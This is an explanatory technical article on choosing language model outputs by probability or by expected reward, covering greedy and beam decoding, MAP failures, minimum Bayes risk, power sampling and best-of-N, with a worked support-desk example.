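# Planning at test time and at training time: optimising language model outputs toward a goal

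## How a language model produces an answer, and what it means to optimise one

A language model is a statistical model that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use these probabilities to build an answer a small piece at a time, usually with methods that favour probable answers. Engineers can instead have the system choose answers for their likely results, such as solving a customer's problem or producing a program that passes its tests. They can do this while the finished model is answering a question, by comparing possible answers, or beforehand, by training the model so that it tends to produce answers with good results.

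### Probabilities over text

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. At each position it takes the tokens so far and computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole text then follows by multiplication. If x is the question and y is an answer consisting of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ, then

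p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". This product is the likelihood of the answer. The complete text with the highest likelihood is the mode.

Developers get these probabilities by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the texts in a very large collection as probable as possible. This procedure doesn't check whether a text is true or useful. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) therefore describes high probability as meaning "typical, not correct". Aboulalaâ also objects to the common phrase that a model predicts the next best word. The model produces a probability for each possible next word without marking any as best, and choosing one is a separate decision that needs its own standard of success.

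*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a small experiment that illustrates the difference between a probable answer and a good one. On one puzzle, an OpenAI model assigned a log-likelihood of −32.84 to its own answer and −52.63 to the solution that the experimenters had marked optimal. If these are natural logarithms, the model's own answer was about 400 million times as probable. Length and wording may account for part of that difference, since each extra token multiplies the probability by a factor below one, and this is only one puzzle. Still, searching more thoroughly for probable text would not have led to the solution marked optimal.

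### Decoding

Decoding is the step that turns the model's probabilities into text. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) argues against calling language models inherently random, because decoding is separate from the model. The same weights can run with a decoder that makes random draws or one that doesn't.

The simplest decoder without random draws is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every position. It needs little compute and is repeatable, but it does not always find the most probable text, because a slightly less probable token now can lead to much more probable ones later. The chapter *Beam Search* in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives an example with a vocabulary of three letters and an end marker. Greedy decoding picks A (probability 0.5), B (0.4), C (0.4) and then the end marker (0.6), for a likelihood of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048. Picking C instead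 of B in second place means taking a token with probability 0.3 rather than 0.4, but B and then the end marker follow with probability 0.6 each, so the text A, C, B has a higher likelihood of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.054.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves by construction that greedy decoding can miss the most likely sequence when that sequence has any probability up to one half. In the constructed model, a "trap token" at the first step diverts greedy decoding, which cannot then recover. The trap cannot work above one half, because if a product of probabilities exceeds one half, so does every factor in it, and greedy decoding will pick each of those tokens.

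Finding the most probable text by checking every possibility is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁰ possible answers that are just ten tokens long. The usual compromise is beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable unfinished texts at each step, while greedy decoding keeps only one.

The other family of decoders draws tokens at random. Aboulalaâ compares a draw to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one per token, where each piece's length is its token's probability. A token with probability 0.45 comes up 45% of the time. The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so drawing one token after another in this way produces whole texts in proportion to their probability. An answer with probability 0.1 appears, on average, in one run out of ten.

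The temperature, T, controls how random the sampling is. The decoder raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. As T approaches zero, the largest probability approaches one and sampling becomes greedy decoding, while a high T makes the probabilities more equal. Many systems also discard the least probable tokens before sampling. According to Aboulalaâ, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set T to 1.0 by default for developers in 2026, DeepSeek uses 0.6 in its web interface, and several of the newest models don't allow any value other than their preset one.

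### Two objectives

All of these decoders use one number, p(y | x). Choosing an answer for the result it produces requires a different number, the reward, which measures how good an answer or its outcome is for the stated goal. For a support desk, the reward might be 1 if the customer's problem is solved and 0 if not.

An evaluator is whatever does the scoring in practice, such as a suite of software tests, a proof checker, or a second model trained to predict human ratings. What it measures often differs from what people want. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) starts with the user's underlying sense of which outputs are acceptable, which usually nobody can measure. A reward function stands in for that sense, and a scoring function, often learned from data, stands in for the reward function. A related tool, the value function, estimates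 the final reward from an unfinished answer or conversation, much as a chess player judges a position in the middle of a game.

With R for the reward, the two ways of choosing are:

By probability: choose the y that maximises p(y | x)

By outcome: choose the y that maximises E[R | x, y]

The E stands for expectation, the average reward over everything that might happen after the model gives answer y, weighted by probability. While p(y | x) in the first rule describes which answers tend to follow such a question in the training text, the second rule requires knowledge of what happens after the answer, which may include how a person reacts to it or whether a piece of code runs.

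The distinction is old in decision theory, and machine translation researchers have used it for years. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) contrasts the same two rules, choosing the output with the highest probability and choosing the one with the highest expected utility, although utility there typically measures how similar two sentences are, not what happens in the world. Aboulalaâ observes that the first rule is a special case of the second, in which an answer gets reward 1 if it matches a random draw from the model word for word, and 0 if it differs by even a comma. Choosing the most probable text therefore already optimises for an exact match, a goal that hardly any user has.

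"Planning", from here on, means the second rule: choosing by expected consequences.

### A support desk

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer its customers, and a customer reports a fault. For simplicity, the model has only three possible replies. Reply A is the stock response that human staff send most often, B is more specific, and C is an unusual reply that asks for the one detail that identifies the fault. In this invented example, the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their chances of solving the customer's problem are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9.

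If each reply is a single token, greedy decoding always sends A and succeeds 30% of the time. Plain sampling from the same model succeeds 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9). Choosing the reply most likely to succeed, still with the same model, means always sending C, which succeeds 90% of the time.

Adjusting the temperature is no substitute, because it flattens or sharpens the model's distribution without using any information about which reply works. Lowering it to 0.5 shifts probability towards A and reduces the success rate to 35%. Raising it to 2 gives 48%, and even an infinite temperature, which makes all three replies equally likely, gives only 57%.

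Always sending C is a large departure from the model's original behaviour, and engineers often want to limit such departures, partly because the evaluator may be wrong about C. The standard measure of how far one probability distribution π has moved from another, p, is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

D(π ‖ p) = Σ π(y) × ln( π(y) / p(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping π and p changes the result. For a rule that always sends C, it comes to ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30.

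One can then ask for the distribution that earns the most reward after paying a price β for each unit of divergence, that is, the π that maximises E[R] − β × D(π ‖ p). As Welleck and colleagues set out, this problem has an exact solution: multiply each answer's original probability by exp(R/β) and rescale. A high price leaves the model almost as it was, and a price near zero gives the pure outcome rule. With each reply's chance of success as its reward, the support desk looks like this:

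| Rule | A | B | C | Problem solved | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30% | 0.51 |
| Plain sampling | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 42% | 0 |
| Reward with price β = 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.238 | 0.587 | 70% | 0.77 |
| Reward with price β = 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.051 | 0.935 | 87% | 1.95 |
| Best expected outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 2.30 |

Greedy decoding also moves away from the model's distribution, but with worse results. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) helps explain why these rules are similar. Greedy decoding and temperature sampling are exact solutions of an optimisation problem that trades the model's score for a token against a term that keeps the distribution spread out. The rows with a penalty on divergence have much the same structure, with the reward in place of the model's score.

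### At test time or at training time

Training time is when developers adjust a model's weights, before it receives a particular question. Test time, also called inference time, is when someone uses the finished model to answer that question. (Statisticians use "inference" for what machine learning researchers call training.) In an MIT lecture, *Inference methods for deep learning*, Isola (2024) describes training as learning a model from data and inference as finding the best answer to a query given a model.

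Suppose the support desk wants reply C. At test time, a program around the model can generate several candidate replies, have an evaluator estimate each one's chance of solving the problem, and send the one with the highest estimate. This is best-of-N, the simplest method of this kind. It can send reply C only if the model generates it as one of the candidates. The model's weights don't change, so the program has to repeat the whole procedure for the next customer's question.

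Optimisation can also happen earlier, during training. In reinforcement learning, developers let the model answer many support questions, record which replies led to a solution, and adjust the weights to make such replies more probable. If training goes well, the model gives C most of the probability, and greedy decoding, which previously failed 70% of the time, now sends the best reply immediately.

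So the two routes can aim at the same target. Welleck and colleagues describe two ways to sample from the reward-weighted distribution behind the table. One is to retrain the model with reinforcement learning and then sample from it in the ordinary way. Another is to leave the model unchanged and approximate the distribution during decoding, by reweighting the next-token probabilities using a reward function that can score unfinished text. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, makes the same distinction between training, which changes the parameters to raise expected reward, and selection at decoding time, which picks among the outputs of a frozen model.

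Training takes a lot of computation, but developers do it once and spread it over all later questions. Isola's lecture gives "amortized inference" as another name for learning. Search takes computation for every question, but it can use facts about this customer that no training example contained. Both methods need an evaluator. The 90% in the example depends on knowing the chances 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 exactly, and a system that mistakenly rated A at 0.95 would consistently send A.

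Before reinforcement learning, a model's probable replies are the ones people typically write. Afterwards, they are to some degree the ones that earned reward, so taking the most probable token no longer means choosing what is typical. Planning, in the sense used here, therefore does not require a visible plan. If training has made C the model's immediate reply, that reply was selected for its consequences, even though the model writes nothing about goals or steps. A model can also write out a numbered plan simply because such plans are a probable response to the request, without anything in the process having compared outcomes.

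Current systems combine training-time and test-time optimisation. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and reports test scores as "the maximum at any effort", where effort sets how much computation the model uses on a question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also describes further training after pretraining, and lists reinforcement-learning environments among the material reviewed. It covers extended thinking, in which the model writes out reasoning before its answer, and the use of several copies of a model on one task. Longer reasoning uses test-time computation on the particular question, even when it is not a search over scored replies like the one at the support desk. Users of Claude Opus 5 can choose how much the model reasons;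 *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists five levels, from low to max, with high as the default.

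## Choosing answers by their probability

Greedy decoding, beam search and low temperatures all move a system towards text that the model rates as probable. Taken to its limit, this approach returns the mode, the single most probable complete text. Researchers call the attempt to find it maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding:

y* = argmax p(y | x)

"Argmax" means the y that makes the expression largest. Most evidence about what modes look like comes from machine translation, where beam search was the standard decoder for years and researchers can compare the output with human translations.

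### Beam search, step by step

Beam search with a width of n starts from a single empty text with a score of zero. At each step it extends every unfinished text by every token in the vocabulary and adds the logarithm of the new token's probability to the text's score, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Finished texts, which end with the end marker, stay as they are. The program then keeps only the n texts with the highest scores and repeats. It stops when the highest-scoring text is finished.

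In the three-letter example from Dive into Deep Learning, greedy decoding committed to A, B and so missed the more probable text A, C, B. A beam of two keeps both A, B (probability 0.20) and A, C (0.15), unless a text starting with another letter is more probable, so it can still find A, C, B. A wider beam is more likely to find the most probable text but can't guarantee it, because the beginning of that text may rank too low to be kept.

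### Empty translations

A decoder can return a bad text because it failed to find the mode, the text the model considers most probable, or because the mode is itself bad. The first is a search error and the second is a model error. Beam search inspects a tiny fraction of possible texts, so one would expect search errors to cause most bad outputs. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) tested this by finding the actual mode.

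Their method relies on the fact that adding a token can only lower a text's probability. Beam search first supplies one complete translation. The program then works through the tree of possible texts and abandons a branch as soon as its score drops below that of the best complete translation so far. Nothing further along that branch could have won, so the text left at the end is the true mode. Stahlberg and Byrne ran this on 2,169 English sentences with a model that translates into German:

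| Decoder | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the end marker. Beam search is meant to find the most probable translation, and it did well largely because it often failed to. Widening the beam to 100 made the search ten times slower, and it still missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences. The translations also became too short, which lowered their BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

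The most probable translation, or mode, can be empty partly because a translation's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks with length. A good translation of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. If the model gives the end marker a probability of 0.001 at the first position, the empty translation is more probable. Consistent with this, the mode was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. A stronger model reduced the share of empty modes to 25.8%.

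Forbidding the empty translation didn't help much. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many were only slightly longer than this minimum. A common remedy is length normalisation, which divides a text's log-probability by its number of tokens. With it, exact search on a subset of the sentences scored 36.4, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. Forcing exact search to match the length of the beam output also gave 37.0, so the most probable translation of a given length was about as good as the one beam search found.

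The amount of misplaced probability that causes this is small. Softmax can never give a token zero probability, so the empty translation always gets some. *Speeding Up Entmax* (2021) compares softmax with alternatives that can assign zero. In English–German translation, the empty translation was more probable than the beam search output in 29.8% of cases with softmax and in 0.2% with 1.5-entmax, one of the alternatives.

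### Why the most probable text can be untypical

Even without any leak, the most probable outcome may not resemble typical ones. Welleck and colleagues repeat an illustration by Dieleman, in which someone flips a coin 100 times with a 0.51 probability of heads each time. The most probable sequence, or mode, is 100 heads. It is about seven times as probable as any particular sequence with 51 heads and 49 tails. But there are about 10²⁹ such sequences, so the flips will almost certainly give a mix close to half and half rather than the mode.

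Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that translation models are in the same position. They trained models to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, drew 1,000 plain samples for each sentence and checked whether the beam search output was among them. For sentences held out from the training collection, it was among them 54.3% to 92.2% of the time, depending on the languages. On separate test sentences, the figure was 44.3% to 49.3% for English and German and only 4.8% to 8.4% for the other two languages, which have little training text. On the test sentences for those two languages, all 1,000 samples together covered less than 1% of the model's probability on average. The empty translation was also rare, appearing about once in the 1,000 samples when it appeared at all.

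Eikema and Aziz blame empty modes on the rule for choosing a text, whereas Stahlberg and Byrne had blamed the model. Eikema and Aziz's samples matched human translations fairly well in length and in the frequency of words and word pairs, while beam search outputs differed from them in both. The probabilities contained useful information about the translation, but drawing one random sample was a poor way to choose one. On the English–German test sentences, single samples averaged 20.5 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, against 34.9 for beam search.

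### Modes of a fixed length

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, agree that a bad mode doesn't prove that the model is bad, but they don't conclude that people should stop looking for modes. They first show that even a perfect model can have a bad mode. Suppose a question has N equally common good answers, and a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten equally common bad answers. A perfect model then gives each good answer probability (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/10. With 20 good answers, the mode is bad only if ε exceeds one third. With 2¹⁰⁰ good answers, their figure for the possible abstracts of a scientific paper, it is bad if ε exceeds 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. In that case, if one training example in a trillion were bad, the mode would be a bad answer, although sampling would produce a bad answer only about once in a trillion draws.

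Other kinds of noise have the opposite effect, spoiling typical samples but not the mode. If every word in a collection of 100-word stories has a one in ten chance of a spelling mistake, a typical sample contains about ten mistakes, and only about one story in 38,000 has none. (The paper gives this probability as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the probability of a mistake in every word.) The most probable story still has no mistakes, because the correct spelling is the most probable choice at each word. Searching for the mode therefore protects against varied errors, but sampling is safer when errors are rare and always take the same form.

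Yoshida and colleagues then searched for modes in larger models. The mode was empty for 57.7% of inputs to a Chinese–English translation model and for 70.7% of the instructions they gave to LLaMA-7B, a base model with seven billion weights. The figures were 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained further on instructions with full answers. The prompts with non-empty modes were mostly factual requests with a single answer, as the argument about N predicts.

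Their remedy is to look for the most probable text of a given length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the most probable translation overall was empty. The most probable translation with exactly four tokens was "Four people died", and with twelve it was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." Across the translation and story models, nearly all of the texts found this way were fluent and relevant when the length was enough for a full sentence.

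For short translations, at least, most of the trouble with the mode seems to come from length. The evidence covers only outputs of up to 12 tokens, because exact search takes too much computation beyond that. Length also wasn't the only problem in the LLaMA models, whose modes included repetitions of the prompt. Eikema and Aziz cite an earlier study of open-ended text that also held length fixed, in which human ratings rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell.

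### Choosing by agreement: minimum Bayes risk and majority voting

Another response to unreliable modes is to choose the text that agrees best with the other texts the model is likely to produce. This is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. In the version that Eikema and Aziz use, a program draws S samples y₁, …, y_S and picks

y* = argmax over h of (1/S) × [ u(y₁, h) + u(y₂, h) + … + u(y_S, h) ]

where h runs over the same samples, and the utility u(y, h) measures how good h would be if y were the correct answer. With 30 samples, the program makes 900 comparisons and returns the text with the highest average. An empty translation that turns up once among 30 resembles none of the others, so it loses. "Risk" in the name means expected loss, and minimising it is the same as maximising expected utility.

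MBR therefore has the same form as the outcome rule, but it averages over other answers the model might have written, not over real consequences. MAP decoding gives credit only for a word-for-word match. If the utility also gives credit for partial agreement, many similar translations can raise each other's scores even when their wording differs.

With METEOR as the utility and 30 samples, MBR averaged 26.0 on the Nepali and Sinhala test sentences, against 24.3 for beam search. For English and German it scored lower than beam search, at 34.4 against 37.1. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, also found no general advantage over beam search, but they found MBR more robust to faulty training data. When they replaced about 10% of the training translations with copies of the source sentence, beam search returned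 a copy about half of the time and MBR less than 10% of the time. Drawing more samples steadily improved the result, whereas widening a beam had eventually made translations worse.

Müller and Sennrich also found that MBR translations reflect the biases of the measure used as the utility. Measures that favour short texts led to translations that were too short, and other measures led to ones that were too long. These results are for the translation systems and word-matching measures of the time, but they illustrate a problem that applies to any chosen score.

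Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, is a simple form of MBR for questions with a short final answer. The program samples many worked solutions, extracts the final answer from each and returns the most common one. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) identifies this and several other popular methods as special cases of MBR, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives the short derivation. If u is 1 when two solutions reach the same final answer and 0 otherwise, a solution's average utility is the share of samples that reach its answer, so the most common answer has the highest average utility.

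Voting can return a different answer from MAP decoding, which picks the single most probable solution, because voting adds up the probabilities of all solutions that reach the same answer. Suppose a model's most probable solution has probability 0.02 and gives the answer 17, and all solutions giving 17 have a total probability of 0.2. Hundreds of less probable solutions give 18, and their total probability is 0.5. MAP decoding returns 17, while a vote over enough samples returns 18.

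More samples make the vote more stable, but not necessarily more accurate. With enough samples, the winner is the answer with the highest total probability under the model, whether or not it is correct. At the support desk, reply A has probability 0.6, so a vote over many samples selects A every time and solves 30% of problems, the same as greedy decoding.

### Power sampling

Power sampling makes probable texts more probable without going all the way to the mode. It draws from the distribution

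p_α(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Z

where α is greater than one and Z is the sum of p(y | x)^α over all possible texts. With α = 4, a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. As α grows without limit, the distribution narrows to the mode.

Power sampling resembles sampling at a temperature of 1/α, but a temperature acts on one token at a time and the power acts on whole texts. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, illustrate the difference with a two-token example. Their printed probabilities add up to only 0.9, so this version corrects them. Suppose a first token "a" leads to a single text with probability 0.4, and a first token "b" leads to three texts with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling compares 0.4² with 0.6² and picks "a" 31% of the time. Power sampling compares 0.4² with 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2² and picks "a" 57% of the time.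 It favours first tokens that lead to a few very probable texts over those that lead to many less probable ones.

Karan and Du describe this as an implicit bias towards planning, though it looks ahead only to how probable the rest of the text will be. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) make the lookahead explicit in *Scalable Power Sampling*. They prove that the power distribution for the next token equals the low-temperature distribution with each token's probability multiplied by a correction factor, then rescaled. The factor is the sum of p^α over every possible completion after that token. They estimate this factor by sampling a few completions for each promising token.

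Nobody can compute Z for realistic texts, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from the 1950s that needs only ratios of probabilities. It works like this:

1. Extend the text by a block of tokens (192 in their experiments), sampling at temperature 1/α.
2. Choose a random position in the text so far and write everything after it again.
3. Replace the old text with the new one with probability min(1, r), where r = [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)], and q is the probability of proposing one text when starting from the other.
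4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add the next block.

Z cancels because it appears in both the top and the bottom of the ratio. With enough repetitions, the resulting texts follow the power distribution exactly, but long texts can require impractically many repetitions. With Karan and Du's settings, the procedure generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

They tested power sampling, which uses no reward or further training, with α = 4 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model for mathematics. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, plain sampling solved 49.6% and power sampling 74.8%. A copy of the model trained by reinforcement learning on similar problems, with a reward for correct answers, solved 78.5%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks outside that copy's training, power sampling solved 57.3% and the trained copy 53.7%.

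Low temperature alone reached 69.0% on MATH500, about three quarters of the method's gain over plain sampling. The paper's most striking margin over reinforcement learning, nearly 60 percentage points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, arose partly because reinforcement learning had made that model worse at programming.

### What the samplers actually do

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) question whether the power distribution explains much of these gains. They ran 400 steps of Karan and Du's sampler and compared it with a simple hill climber that scores a new text only by its probability. As α rose, the sampler behaved more and more like the hill climber. It got stuck at highly probable texts instead of moving among them as the theory requires.

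They found a related problem in Power-SMC, a faster method that generates many texts in parallel and regularly replaces low-weight texts with copies of high-weight ones. Of 64 texts, about eight held nearly all the weight after 64 tokens. By the end, all the texts came from six distinct beginnings.

If these programs are really just searching for probable text, a cruder search should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues therefore tried best-of-N with the model's own likelihood as the score. In one variant, the program writes 16 texts in parallel, and every 64 tokens it keeps the four most probable and copies them. That is close to beam search with long random steps. The results for the base model Qwen2.5-7B were:

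| Method | MATH500 problems solved |
|---|---|
| Baseline decoding | 39.0% |
| Low temperature (T = 0.25) | 63.1% |
| Best-of-N by total log-probability | 62.6% |
| Best-of-N by average log-probability per token | 67.2% |
| Best-of-N with copying every 64 tokens | 70.0% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% |

The copying variant achieves about nine tenths of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling. The comparison doesn't include Karan and Du's sampler, so the case against that sampler is based on its behaviour rather than its accuracy.

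Talwar and colleagues also trained a model to produce the power distribution directly. They used the formula from the support desk example, where the best distribution under a divergence penalty of weight β multiplies each original probability by exp(R/β). If the reward R is β(α − 1) × ln p(y | x), the result is p(y | x)^α. Power sampling therefore maximises a reward minus a penalty for divergence, with the reward based on the model's own log-probability. On the base model, this training collapsed into answers that were far too short, the same failure that Stahlberg and Byrne had found in translation. The existing samplers avoid this failure because they never get close to the power distribution. On an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the method that matched the power distribution more closely did best, solving 78.4% of MATH500 against 76.9% for Power-SMC. On Phi-3.5-mini, it did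 worse than Power-SMC.

There is some evidence on the other side. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, improved step 2 of Karan and Du's algorithm. Most random positions fall in the middle of a routine calculation, so rewriting from there rarely changes the approach. Their program more often chooses positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 67.4% to 71.9%. They also compared their sampler with a version of best-of-N that ranks answers by average log-probability, using roughly the same number of tokens. Their sampler did better in all six comparisons when best-of-N sampled at the normal temperature, and in five of six when it sampled at a low temperature.

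That comparison doesn't settle the dispute, because it leaves out the copying variant, which had nearly matched Power-SMC on MATH500 with the Qwen2.5-7B base model. On problems from the AIME, a harder mathematics competition, Zhou and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 5.7% at low temperature to 9.4%, while Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) found no gain from power sampling over greedy decoding. A careful search for high-probability answers probably helps small models with mathematics, and it seems to matter little whether the search samples from the power distribution or just moves towards more probable text.

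### When likelihood can stand in for correctness

At the support desk, sharpening lowers the success rate from 42% to 31%. Raising the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the fourth power and rescaling gives about 0.941, 0.059 and 0.0007, so reply C, which works 90% of the time, almost disappears. Sharpening favours the most common reply, which here is not the one that works best. A better sampler wouldn't help, because these figures already assume exact sampling from the sharpened distribution.

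Likelihood can stand in for correctness when right answers to the kind of question at hand tend to be more probable than wrong ones. Karan and Du found this on MATH500, where answers from higher-probability regions were more often correct. The pattern was much weaker on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where Talwar and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 31.9% with Power-SMC, compared with 31.4% at low temperature. Developers can test for the pattern with little effort by checking whether a model's more probable answers are right more often on questions with known answers.

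The candidates also need to be comparable in length. On MATH500 with the Qwen2.5-7B base model, Talwar and colleagues found that ranking by total log-probability did slightly worse than low temperature alone, while ranking by average log-probability per token did clearly better. With the two instruction-tuned models, both rankings beat low temperature and differed by about one percentage point at most. When a right answer can be expressed in many ways, some method also has to pool them, as majority voting does for final answers. Otherwise, a bad answer that is rarer overall but always worded the same way can rank first.

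When an independent check exists, such as a test suite for a program, a system can use it to choose an answer instead of assuming that probable answers are good. Voting or ranking by likelihood is most useful when no such check is available and the question resembles ones that the training text usually answers correctly. These methods are less suited to finding the reply most likely to fix a customer's problem, because the training text mostly records what staff wrote and seldom whether it worked.

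## Drawing many answers and keeping the best-scored one

Best-of-N draws N answers to a question independently from the model, has an evaluator score each one, and returns the answer with the highest score. The score can represent any quality the evaluator's builders want more of, including persuasiveness. The method doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, and the independent draws can run in parallel. It takes N times the computation of a single answer, plus the scoring.

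### The distribution that best-of-N produces

Best-of-N still returns a random answer, but with different probabilities from the model's own. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y if all N draws do, which happens with probability F(y)^N. Subtracting the cases where all N draws score strictly lower leaves the probability that y wins:

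π_N(y | x) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any model with finitely many possible answers, provided no two answers have the same score.

At the support desk, a perfect evaluator ranks reply C (which works 90% of the time) above B (50%) and B above A (30%). With N = 4, the program sends A only if all four draws are A, which has probability 0.6⁴, or 0.13. It sends B if the draws include B but not C, which has probability 0.9⁴ − 0.6⁴, or 0.53. It sends C in the remaining 34% of cases. The desk now solves about 61% of problems, up from 42% with a single draw.

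| N | A | B | C | Problem solved | KL divergence from the model | ln N − (N−1)/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 42% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 50% | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 61% | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 83% | 1.62 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 90% | 2.29 | 3.17 |

### How far it moves from the model

For years, researchers used the formula in the last column as the exact KL divergence between best-of-N and the model. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound:

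D(π_N ‖ p) ≤ ln N − (N−1)/N

The formula comes from an idealised case in which the model has so many possible answers that it never writes the same one twice. Each answer has a rank u, the share of the model's draws that score lower. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, u has density N × u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-N answers, which is ln N plus N − 1 times the average of ln u. That average is −1/N, so the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

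With only three possible replies, many of the draws are duplicates, so choosing among them changes less. At N = 4 the divergence is 0.52, against a bound of 0.64. As N grows, the bound rises without limit, but the true divergence can't exceed 2.30, its value when C is always sent. For long texts, where any particular wording is very unlikely, the bound is usually close to the true divergence.

The bound grows roughly as the logarithm of N, so going from 10 draws to 1,000 raises it only from 1.40 to 5.91. The benefit is also limited, as Beirami and colleagues show that the best of N draws beats a fresh draw from the same model at most N/(N+1) of the time, counting ties as half. This is because each of N + 1 draws from one model is equally likely to be the best, and best-of-N has N of them to choose from. At the support desk with N = 4, the win rate is 76%, and the limit is 80%.

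They also analyse a variant that keeps drawing until an answer reaches a set score. If the support desk accepts only reply C, the variant takes ten draws on average and solves 90% of problems, compared with 76% for best-of-10. But the desk has to know in advance which score to require. In their examples, the variant also won less often than best-of-N at the same divergence from the model.

### The reward-tilted distribution

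Best-of-N is a practical recipe, and one can ask how close it comes to the best possible trade between reward and divergence. The opening example used the exact solution to that trade without deriving it. The problem is to find the distribution π that maximises

E[r] − β × D(π ‖ p)

where r is the reward and β is the price of each unit of divergence. Define the reward-tilted distribution as

π*(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

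where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β × ln(π*/p) + β × ln Z. Putting this in place of r in the objective turns it into

β × ln Z − β × D(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best choice.

For the support desk with β = 0.2, the factors exp(r/β) are about 4.5 for A, 12.2 for B and 90 for C. After rescaling, C's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.59, which accounts for the success rate of about 70% in the opening example.

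Best-of-N approximates a distribution of this kind. When each single answer is very improbable, the formula for π_N is close to

N × p(y | x) × F(y)^(N−1) = N × p(y | x) × exp((N − 1) × ln F(y))

which is the tilted distribution with ln F(y) as the reward and 1/(N − 1) as the price β. Drawing more answers therefore has the same effect as lowering the price of divergence. The difference is that best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while the tilted distribution also uses their size. Best-of-4 often sends B, because B beats the common reply A. Tilting with β = 0.2 favours C much more strongly, because C's reward is so much higher.

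This difference has a fairly small effect on performance. Beirami and colleagues compared the two methods on a small model with three outcomes and found that they gave quite different probabilities but almost the same win rate for a given divergence. At the support desk, best-of-4 solves 61% of problems, and no distribution with the same divergence of 0.52 could solve more than about 65%.

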